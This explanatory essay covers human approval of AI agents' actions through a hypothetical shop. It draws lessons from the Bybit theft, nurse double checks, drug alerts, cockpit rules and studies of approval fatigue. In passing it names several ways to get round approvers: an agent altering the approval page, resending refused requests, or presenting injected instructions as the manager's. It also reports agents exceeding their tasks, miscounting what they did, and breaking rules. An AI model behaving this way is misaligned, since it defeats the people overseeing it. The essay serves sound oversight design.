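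In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a *market access rule* in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price or size suggests a mistake. A warning that a trader can dismiss doesn't meet this requirement. The broker must review the controls at least once a year and generally keep them under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer who wants to trade faster can't loosen them. The London desk was selling on European exchanges, and the Financial Conduct Authority applied a UK rule that requires firms to have effective controls against erroneous orders.

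Reviews are necessary because people loosen limits and forget about them. One of Citi's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citi raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. If the shop raises its agent's refund limit for the holiday season, the new limit should expire automatically in January.

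Hard limits also stop legitimate actions. For example, the shop may need to refund 500 customers in one day because a batch of coffee machines is faulty. Somebody must then be able to raise the limit, but it shouldn't be the person or agent it has just blocked, because a limit they could raise themselves would only delay them.

### Wallets that need several signatures

Anyone who has the private key, a secret number, to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. There is usually no bank to reverse a theft. A *multi-signature wallet* requires several keys to approve a payment, such as three out of five, which reduces the risk from one stolen key or one dishonest employee.

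On the Ethereum network, such a wallet is typically a *smart contract*, a program stored on the blockchain that holds the funds, a list of owners and the number of signatures required. When someone proposes a transaction, software computes a short code, called a hash, from its exact contents. Each signer then signs the hash with their own key. If enough listed owners have signed and their signatures match the transaction, the contract carries it out. If someone changes the amount after the owners sign, the hash changes and the signatures no longer match.

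This is stronger than a manager's click on "approve", which may not be tied to any exact content. But the contract can check only what the keys signed, not what the owners saw on their screens when they signed.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. News organizations called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

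Bybit used a multi-signature wallet from a company called Safe and required at least three signers. Instead of stealing the signers' keys, the thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and used that access to change the web page where Bybit's employees reviewed transactions. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the altered code targeted only particular Bybit wallets, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice anything.

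The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to the intended destination. But the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet's contract, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signatures were genuine and the contract worked as designed. With that control, the thieves could move the money without further approval from Bybit's signers.

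The evidence for this account is good. Bybit released an interim report in which the security firm Sygnia traced the theft to the developer's machine, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Another firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusion. So did Safe, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, even though Safe had an interest in blaming Bybit. Researchers attribute the theft to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea.

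Bybit's signers had the authority to refuse the transaction but had no reason to, because they could not see clearly what they were approving. They held separate keys but were not independent, because they all relied on the same web page and one false display could deceive them all. Requiring ten signatures instead of three would have made little difference if all ten signers had looked at that page. The blockchain treated the transaction as final, so there was no time to reverse the theft.

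A separate display would have given the signers a chance to notice that the web page was wrong. Many people keep their keys on a small hardware device with its own screen, which a hacked web page can't alter. But for complicated transactions the screen may show only a long string of code, and a signer who can't interpret it has to trust the web page. Someone could instead decode the transaction on another computer, with software from a different supplier, and compare the result with the request.

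The screen showed a transfer, which would spend some of the money, but the disguised request changed who could spend all of it. This is another case of the O'Hara problem. A wallet can apply a stricter rule to changes of control, such as a 24-hour veto window, without slowing routine transfers. A thief who tricked the signers into handing over control would then still have to wait a day.

The shop could be vulnerable in the same way without owning any cryptocurrency. Its agent maintains the servers, and one of them may host the page where the manager and the engineer approve deletions. A faulty update by the agent, or an attacker who has taken over the agent, could then make the page show them both "delete 90 duplicate records" when the command awaiting approval would delete 9,000. The shop should run the approval page on a system that the agent can't change.

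## The record in hospitals and cockpits

Errors as large as Citibank's are too rare for anyone to measure how often a second signature prevents them. Hospitals offer better evidence because nurses give thousands of doses a day, and researchers can watch them and count the mistakes.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, such as insulin or chemotherapy, before a patient gets it. In an *independent double check*, each nurse works alone. If a doctor prescribes 10 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms, each nurse looks up the weight, calculates 120 milligrams and checks the syringe before they compare answers.

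In a *primed* check, the first nurse says the dose is 120 milligrams and asks the second to confirm it. If the first nurse misread the weight, the second may see the number she expects.

Hospitals usually ask two people to check independently, but the first checker primes the second by sharing information. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital (*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, 2026). The hospital required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently for only 1% of those doses and shared information during the check for 93%.

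The team compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. It counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, apart from mistakes in timing, which helps explain the high rates:

| Hospital's rule for the medicine | Errors per 100 doses with a second check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete one |
|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 |
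| Double check optional | 29 | 37 |

Among doses for which the hospital required a second check, completing the check made no measurable difference. But only 231 of those doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Where the check was optional, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time, and those doses had fewer errors. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure. The researchers didn't assign the checks at random, so something else may explain the difference in errors. Still, the result fits the idea that a second person helps more when somebody has a reason to ask.

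*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 systematic review that found only three good studies of double-checking. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. In one experiment from that review, researchers planted errors and had pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient. When one nurse rightly became suspicious, the second nurse sometimes reassured them.

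### What happened when a hospital stopped

A children's intensive care unit in the United States dropped most of its mandatory double checks. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) found no difference in error rates or patient harm after the change. The study covered 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines over 40 months, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024).

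A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 for a single check. Much of the extra time went to finding a second nurse, which took between 2 and 32 minutes. The software locked the first nurse's computer during the search, so the double-check rule delayed her other work as well as the medicine.

This result has two limits. The study used reported errors, and staff don't report every mistake. Also, computers now calculate many doses, and nurses scan barcodes to match the medicine to the patient, so a second nurse has fewer errors left to catch.

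Barcodes can't catch a wrong prescription, however. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The scanner confirmed the patient, the drug and the dose because all three matched the order. The nurse gave the injection, then realized the dose seemed too high and treated the patient with sugar in time. A rule that compares the shop agent's tool call with the manager's request would also miss an error in the request.

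### Do independent checks work when nurses really do them?

In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomized trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors in a simulated ward, sometimes alone and sometimes with an independent double check.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |
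| Five years or more | 63% | 83% |

The double check therefore reduced misses from 34% to 22%. Two nurses whose mistakes were unrelated would have missed 11%. By the formula for two approvers, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the nurses' mistakes, although some of the gap arose because nurses made less effort. Less experienced nurses caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, much like the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot.

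The overall gain came from the experienced nurses. The small drop among the others could be chance.

Westbrook argues that hospitals should end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She stresses that people make less effort when they work in pairs, but doesn't mention that independent checks caught more errors overall. Her stronger argument is that the checks are impractical. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they couldn't do independent checks on a busy ward. Each second check takes about six to nine minutes, and one children's hospital spent about 300 nursing hours a day on them.

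Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of an available colleague. Training, reminders and barcode records improved compliance in some studies, but two recorded signatures don't show that both people thought about the dose.

Even when people do a check, it may not cover the part that is wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses missed all 29 errors that were still catchable when they reached the double check. In 14 cases, they discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake.

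### The case for keeping the checks

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, accepts that good studies are scarce but still defends using independent double checks judiciously in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Its Canadian counterpart likewise warns that too many checks cause fatigue, and recommends placing them where they have the most effect.

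*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, offers only weak evidence that having a second nurse check the preparation of every drug reduces errors. Of the 30 units that did this, 8 reported frequent errors, compared with 24 of the 34 that checked only high-alert drugs and 9 of the 24 that checked none. There is no obvious reason why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none, so the units may differ mainly in how willing they are to report mistakes.

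The ISRCTN registry (2026) lists a British study that will replace routine double checks with single checks in six hospital services. The study is due to run until April 2028, and its main purpose is to find out whether a larger randomized trial would be practical. Its organizers estimate that double-checking costs the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year.

The hospital results are further evidence against requiring a second approver for every refund, but not against requiring one for a permanent mass deletion. A catastrophic error may be too rare to occur even once in 38,000 doses, and the shop deletes old backups much less often than a nurse gives an injection.

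### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software also checks prescriptions and warns the doctor if, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning, so it is a soft block like the one the Citi trader overrode.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%.

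Many alerts are irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had experts judge the overrides. For allergy alerts, the experts considered 63% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the figure ranged from 0% to 95%, which suggests that the alerts, the hospitals or the experts' standards varied widely. Doctors often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

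Claude Code users approve nearly every request, but their approval rate is ambiguous in the same way, because most of those requests are probably harmless. The shop would have to examine a sample of approved requests to find out whether its manager was approving good actions or approving requests without checking them.

The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses judged their own vigilance, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the shop's estimated eight requests a day would fall in the safer group.

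It is also unclear whether the alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a useful reduction or a small increase. So even if a new warning leads the shop's manager to refuse more deletions, the shop still needs to check whether fewer customers lose their records.

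### Two people in the cockpit

On an airliner, one pilot, the *pilot flying*, controls the aircraft's path. The other, the *pilot monitoring*, watches the instruments, usually handles the radio, and speaks up if the speed or altitude departs from the plan. If the pilot flying doesn't respond, the pilot monitoring can take over the controls.

The pilot monitoring knows the plan in advance and can notice a mistake without waiting for a request. The shop's manager sees only what the agent sends her, unless the agent has to give her a plan first and somebody checks its actions against that plan.

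On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The copilot locked the door, which was reinforced to keep hijackers out, and the captain could not get back in. The copilot then flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Three days later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, the second person is usually a flight attendant. EASA also allowed airlines to use equivalent measures.

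A flight attendant can't fly the plane or recognize most piloting errors, so this rule is much weaker than the US Air Force's two-person concept for nuclear weapons. But she can see that a pilot has collapsed, call for help and open the door. The shop could give a similar role to a bookkeeper who can't read a database command but knows how to suspend the agent's credentials when the engineer is unreachable.

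### Why Europe relaxed the rule, then restored it

EASA surveyed people in aviation in early 2016 and received almost 3,800 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To stop pilots from dominating the result, it gave more weight to airlines, authorities and trade associations. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports that respondents called the measure ineffective or inappropriate in 165 of the 268 answers in this weighted group and supported it in 81.

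The most common objection was that the rule harmed security. Respondents also mentioned new safety risks, distraction and extra work for the cabin crew. Many preferred better medical and psychological care for pilots. According to FlightGlobal, an EASA task force had also concluded that areas such as medical assessment had the most room for improvement, but it knew of no incident caused by letting cabin crew into the cockpit temporarily.

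In July 2016, EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing the risks. The survey behind this decision measured opinions, and EASA warned that the respondents might not represent the industry.

In May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times, mainly because a lone pilot may fall ill. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) lists four serious events with only one pilot in the cockpit, including one on a 2024 Lufthansa flight, when the copilot lost consciousness while the captain was out.

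EASA says experience in countries that require two people in the cockpit, such as the United States, China and Japan, indicates that the rule hasn't created greater risks than the one it addresses. EASA gives no figures for this comparison, and such events are so rare that figures might be inconclusive.

The new version also gives airlines more specific advice. They should define what the second person does, train that person and keep the door open as briefly as possible. They should not send the most senior flight attendant, who may be needed in the cabin in an emergency. The guidance remains a recommendation, and authorities may accept an equally safe alternative.

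### A machine that saves pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died in them.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, briefly takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply. It acts only at the last instant, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The pilot can override it.

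Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both organizations helped develop it, but the saves are fairly convincing. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness and his F-16 headed for the ground until the system pulled it up. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading Auto GCAS in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

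### A machine that fought them

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also moved an aircraft's controls without the pilots' approval. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX, whose larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

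| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in its original form |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The aircraft's position and performance, and a terrain map | One sensor, with no comparison with the other |
| When it acted | Just before a predicted crash | Whenever the sensor showed too steep an angle, again and again |
| Warning | Marks on the pilot's display close in before it acts | None that identified MCAS, which the pilots' manual didn't explain |
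| Pilot's power to override | A direct override | Switches that cut power to the tail's motor, if the crew recognized the problem in time |

The 737 MAX pilots had a way to stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. But they didn't record everything that happened, so the next crew didn't know about it.

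The Ethiopian crew also cut the power. By then, the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail far enough with the hand-operated wheel. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override that works early in an emergency may not work a minute later.

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS can act only once each time the angle gets too steep, and the pilots can always pull the nose up against it. US regulators let the plane fly again in November 2020.

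The shop's emergency rule could fail the way MCAS did. Suppose the agent may delete temporary files without approval when a monitor reports that the disk is full, and the monitor gets stuck at 99%. The agent deletes some files, sees the same reading and deletes more. To prevent this, the shop can require a separate measurement of the free space, allow only one round of deletions, and tell the engineer in advance how to stop the agent.

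### From nurses and pilots to an agent's approver

Of these findings, the one about primed checks carries over most directly to AI agents. A manager who reads "refund $400 for a broken coffee machine" before opening the order is like the second nurse who hears the dose before checking it. The shop's software can hide the agent's figure until the manager has looked up the price herself, while a hospital can only ask nurses in a crowded room to keep quiet.

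A nurse prepares medicines about as fast as a colleague could check them, but an agent can propose 200 deletions in a minute. At 6.4 minutes per check, the average in Westbrook's hospital, checking them all would take about 21 hours. The shop would need to limit how many requests the agent can make, or have the manager check a sample and a fixed rule check the rest.

Delay usually does less harm in the shop than in a hospital, because most refunds can wait until the afternoon, but a child in pain suffers while a nurse looks for a colleague.

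Two nurses or two pilots have had similar training, so they may share misconceptions, but each also knows which mistakes the other is likely to make, such as misplacing a decimal point. An agent may make a mistake that no colleague would, like inventing an order number that looks real. The manager is unlikely to make that mistake herself, so she is a more independent checker than a second nurse, but she is also less likely to look for it. The hospital and cockpit studies can't show which effect is larger.

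Detection rates from simulations probably don't carry over at all. In the 2026 trial, the nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses. If only one in 100 of the agent's proposals is wrong, the manager will spend most of her time approving good ones, and two people at the shop will probably catch less than the 78% of errors that the nurses caught.

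## Writing approval requests that people can judge

The shop's manager can catch a bad action only if she reads the request and it contains enough information to judge the action. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code, and its usage data showed that people approved about 93% of requests.

### A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Suppose 2 of every 100 requests are bad. One manager refuses both, along with 5 good ones. Another refuses 7 at random without reading any. Both managers approve 93% of requests, but the second also approves, on average, 93% of the bad ones.

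A low approval rate doesn't prove that people are paying attention either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. The 34 people who were asked to approve or refuse every action refused about 27% of the requests, far more than Claude Code's users do. They still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, and 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which wasn't part of any task.

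Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The same argument is weaker for the timesheet.

Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. How well an "ask" rule protects the shop depends on how well people judge the requests that follow. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

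### How supervision changes with experience

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does from when it starts until it next stops.

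Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This is plausible, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) similarly found that developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it and review its work afterwards. But many interruptions have little to do with danger. About 32% of them supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

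The study also classified 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic's customers made through its programming interface:

| Type of call | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the first two figures are probably too high. But it couldn't detect reviews that happened later in a customer's own system. It also couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests.

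The sample is made up of calls rather than agents, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits has far more weight than one that makes a single payment. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Even so, the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000.

People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic argues that laws requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion because it sells the agents, but experiments also give reasons to doubt that approving every action works.

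### What people miss

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because these are self-reports. One interviewee complained that an agent that needs a click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

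People also miss errors when they believe they have checked. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In some tasks, the faulty code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

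A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, this comparison is only a rough guide. Participants also caught 51% of hidden faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first, after they had seen their first-half results. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but it would take the shop little effort to show its manager what happened after she approved a request.

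Those who caught a fault spent almost twice as long on the task, but some of that extra time may have gone into repairing the fault. So this doesn't mean that the shop should make its manager wait before she can click "approve".

### Repeated warnings lose their effect

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before people used AI agents. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of that research, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. This effect is called habituation, and it also appears in brain scans. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the brain's response weakens as warnings repeat.

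Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they received permission warnings. By the end, participants heeded the warnings much less, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that such changes got people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

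Habituation can also spread from harmless messages to serious ones, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. *The Fog of Warnings* found in experiments that people who had got used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look different or require a different response helped.

If a shop uses the same box and green button for refunds and permanent deletions, a manager who approves forty refunds a day will get used to clicking through both. The deletion request could instead require her to type how many records she expects to lose before it shows how many the agent would delete, which also keeps the agent's number from influencing her estimate. But she can get used to a new layout too, so the shop should also reduce the number of requests.

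### More work than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, or proposed code changes. The engineers roughly met that target within ten months. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

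| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| People approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a limited capacity for detailed review, although some may have read a pull request carefully and approved it without comment.

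The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring about the code. But that measure excludes faults nobody had noticed. The result is also less reassuring for the shop, because an engineer can reverse a bad code change but not a permanent deletion.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024, and human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. The gap in review between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it.

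Using AI to review the extra work doesn't seem to remove the difficulty of keeping up, judging by survey results in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). But teams may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, which would hide some of its benefit.

The choice of agent also affects how much people have to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

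The shop can base the number of daily approval requests on how much time its manager has. If she can spare an hour a day and a careful decision takes five minutes, she can make 12 decisions a day. If the agent proposes 30 actions in a day, the software should hold the other 18 until she has time, and the shop should look for more actions that it can make reversible or cover with a standing permission.

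Asking at the right moments also helps. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues let 48 people correct an agent's mistakes, either at the end of a task or at points a mathematical model had chosen along the way. The intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model assumes people can go back and redo faulty steps, so an irreversible action needs its own check just before it happens, even if that takes longer.

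### The same deletion, requested badly and well

Suppose 90 of the shop's customers are in the database twice, and the manager asks the agent to remove the extra copies. The agent writes a command that deletes every record whose email address is on a list of duplicates. Both copies have the same address, so the command would erase both. A poor request might look like this:

> The agent wants to run a database command:
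> `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email IN (SELECT email FROM duplicates)`
> Reason: remove 90 duplicate customers, as requested
> Options: Allow / Always allow / Deny

The manager can't read the command, and the reason matches what she remembers asking for, so she will probably approve it. A good request for the same command would give her this:

| Field | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Permanently erase 180 records from the live customer database (full list attached) |
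| Predicted effect | 90 customers will have no record left; 61 of them ordered something in the past year |
| How to undo it | The engineer can restore the records from last night's backup for 30 days, without today's changes; after that, nobody can |
| Who asked for it | You, Thursday at 3:10 p.m.: "Where a customer is in there twice, remove the extra copy" |
| Outside evidence | The approval program counted the records itself at 10:02 a.m.; the engineer last restored a backup successfully on Tuesday |
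| Expiry | Lapses at 5 p.m. today without an answer; once you and the engineer approve, valid for 15 minutes and only if the records haven't changed |
| Options | Refuse this command / Stop the whole cleanup / Ask a question / Approve once |

She doesn't need to understand databases to see that 180 is twice as many records as she expected. She can refuse, and the agent can write a command that keeps one copy of each.

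**Action and target.** The request lists the records the agent will change instead of describing a goal. UT Austin's course slides *Authorization you build* give the example "fix grades and notify everyone", which leaves the agent to work out whose grades to change while changing them.

An approval request is easier to judge if it states the command's predicted effect, because a command that looks harmless can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that didn't explain what would happen to the files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Anthropic considers it unreasonable to expect office workers to judge such commands.

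The line on **how to undo the action** names the person who can undo it, the copy to restore and the deadline. The shop can take these details from its list of the agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. In their survey, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to approve deleting files than other requests.

The software should show **who asked for the action** by copying that person's words from its own record of messages. If the agent writes this part, it can report a vague remark as permission, or present an instruction hidden in a customer's email as the manager's own. In this example, the original wording also shows that she wanted to remove only one of the two copies.

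An agent can be wrong about what it has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype. One person wanted a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two. The shop's approval program should therefore count the records itself rather than rely on the agent's count.

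**Options.** The poor request offers "Always allow", so a tired person can grant a standing permission with one click. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, and suggest distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. Asking the agent a question can also change what it does. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), two open models broke a rule in 65.6% of runs when the user left the decision to them, 28.1% when the user was silent, and 12.5% when the user asked why. Each figure comes from only 32 runs.

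Making a request clearer may not be enough for people to judge it accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgments were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Before relying on its requests, the shop should test whether people catch known mistakes in them.

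### An approval covers one exact action

Suppose the manager approves a corrected command that would erase 90 records. Before the agent runs it, a colleague adds 40 addresses to the list of duplicates, so the same command would now erase 130 records. If her approval covers the command itself, the agent could erase 40 records she has never seen.

Her approval should instead cover the 90 records themselves. The software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the list of records, their contents and the command. Before the deletion, it computes the hash again and stops if the hash has changed. The approval should also work only once, so nobody can reuse it after restoring the agent to an earlier state. If another company runs a tool the agent uses, that company may change the tool after the approval, so the software should check the tool's version where it can.

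UT Austin recommends rechecking at the last possible moment. If something has changed, the software should stop and prepare a new request instead of applying the old approval. In an experiment in *EnvOS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 failed all ten cases when details changed without notice during a task, but passed all ten when the final review page showed the current details.

A recheck covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. The database won't show that a customer phoned this morning about a lawsuit and that the shop now has to keep her record. An expiry time limits how long such news can go unnoticed. In UT Austin's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes from when the person gives it, so the limit doesn't rush their decision. The request itself can wait until 5 p.m.

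If nobody answers by the deadline, the software should treat the silence as a refusal, unless the shop has chosen a veto window or an emergency rule for that action. The manager may be silent because she agrees, but she may also be on a plane or may never have received the message. An attacker who controls the agent could also send requests when she is away.

A refusal has to last, too. If the manager wrongly approves a bad request 30% of the time, and the agent can send it three times as though it were new, the chance that she approves it at least once is

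1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

This assumes that she judges the request afresh each time. The software should therefore block a repeated request unless something relevant has changed, in which case it should show her the earlier refusal.

### Payments approved in advance

Sometimes nobody can approve the exact action because its details aren't known yet. The shop may want its agent to buy coffee machines as soon as a wholesaler cuts the price, even at three in the morning. The owner can set limits for these purchases in a *mandate*, a standing permission that other companies can check. She signs the limits with a private key so that any change to them can be detected, and the agent presents the mandate when it buys something.

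Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for such mandates, in September 2025. In its original design, a buyer who is present signs a *cart mandate* for the exact items and price. A buyer who will be away signs an *intent mandate* in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. A third mandate lets banks and card networks see that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

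The shop's advance mandate could have three limits:

| Limit | Terms | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $380 per machine and $7,600 in total | A wrong price or an extra zero in the quantity |
| Seller | Two named wholesalers | Payment to a fake shop with a tempting offer |
| Time | Until Friday at 6 p.m. | A purchase next month, when the shop no longer needs the machines |

The signature proves what the owner allowed, but not how much the agent has already spent. A party outside the agent, such as the payment company, has to keep a running total across both wholesalers and all copies of the agent. The owner also needs a way to cancel the mandate before Friday.

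Vague terms leave more decisions to the agent. "Good coffee machines under $380" would let it buy a poor model for $379, so the owner should name the models she wants and require that the shop accept returns. She should also check the terms on a device that the agent can't alter, so that a false display can't mislead her as one misled Bybit's signers.

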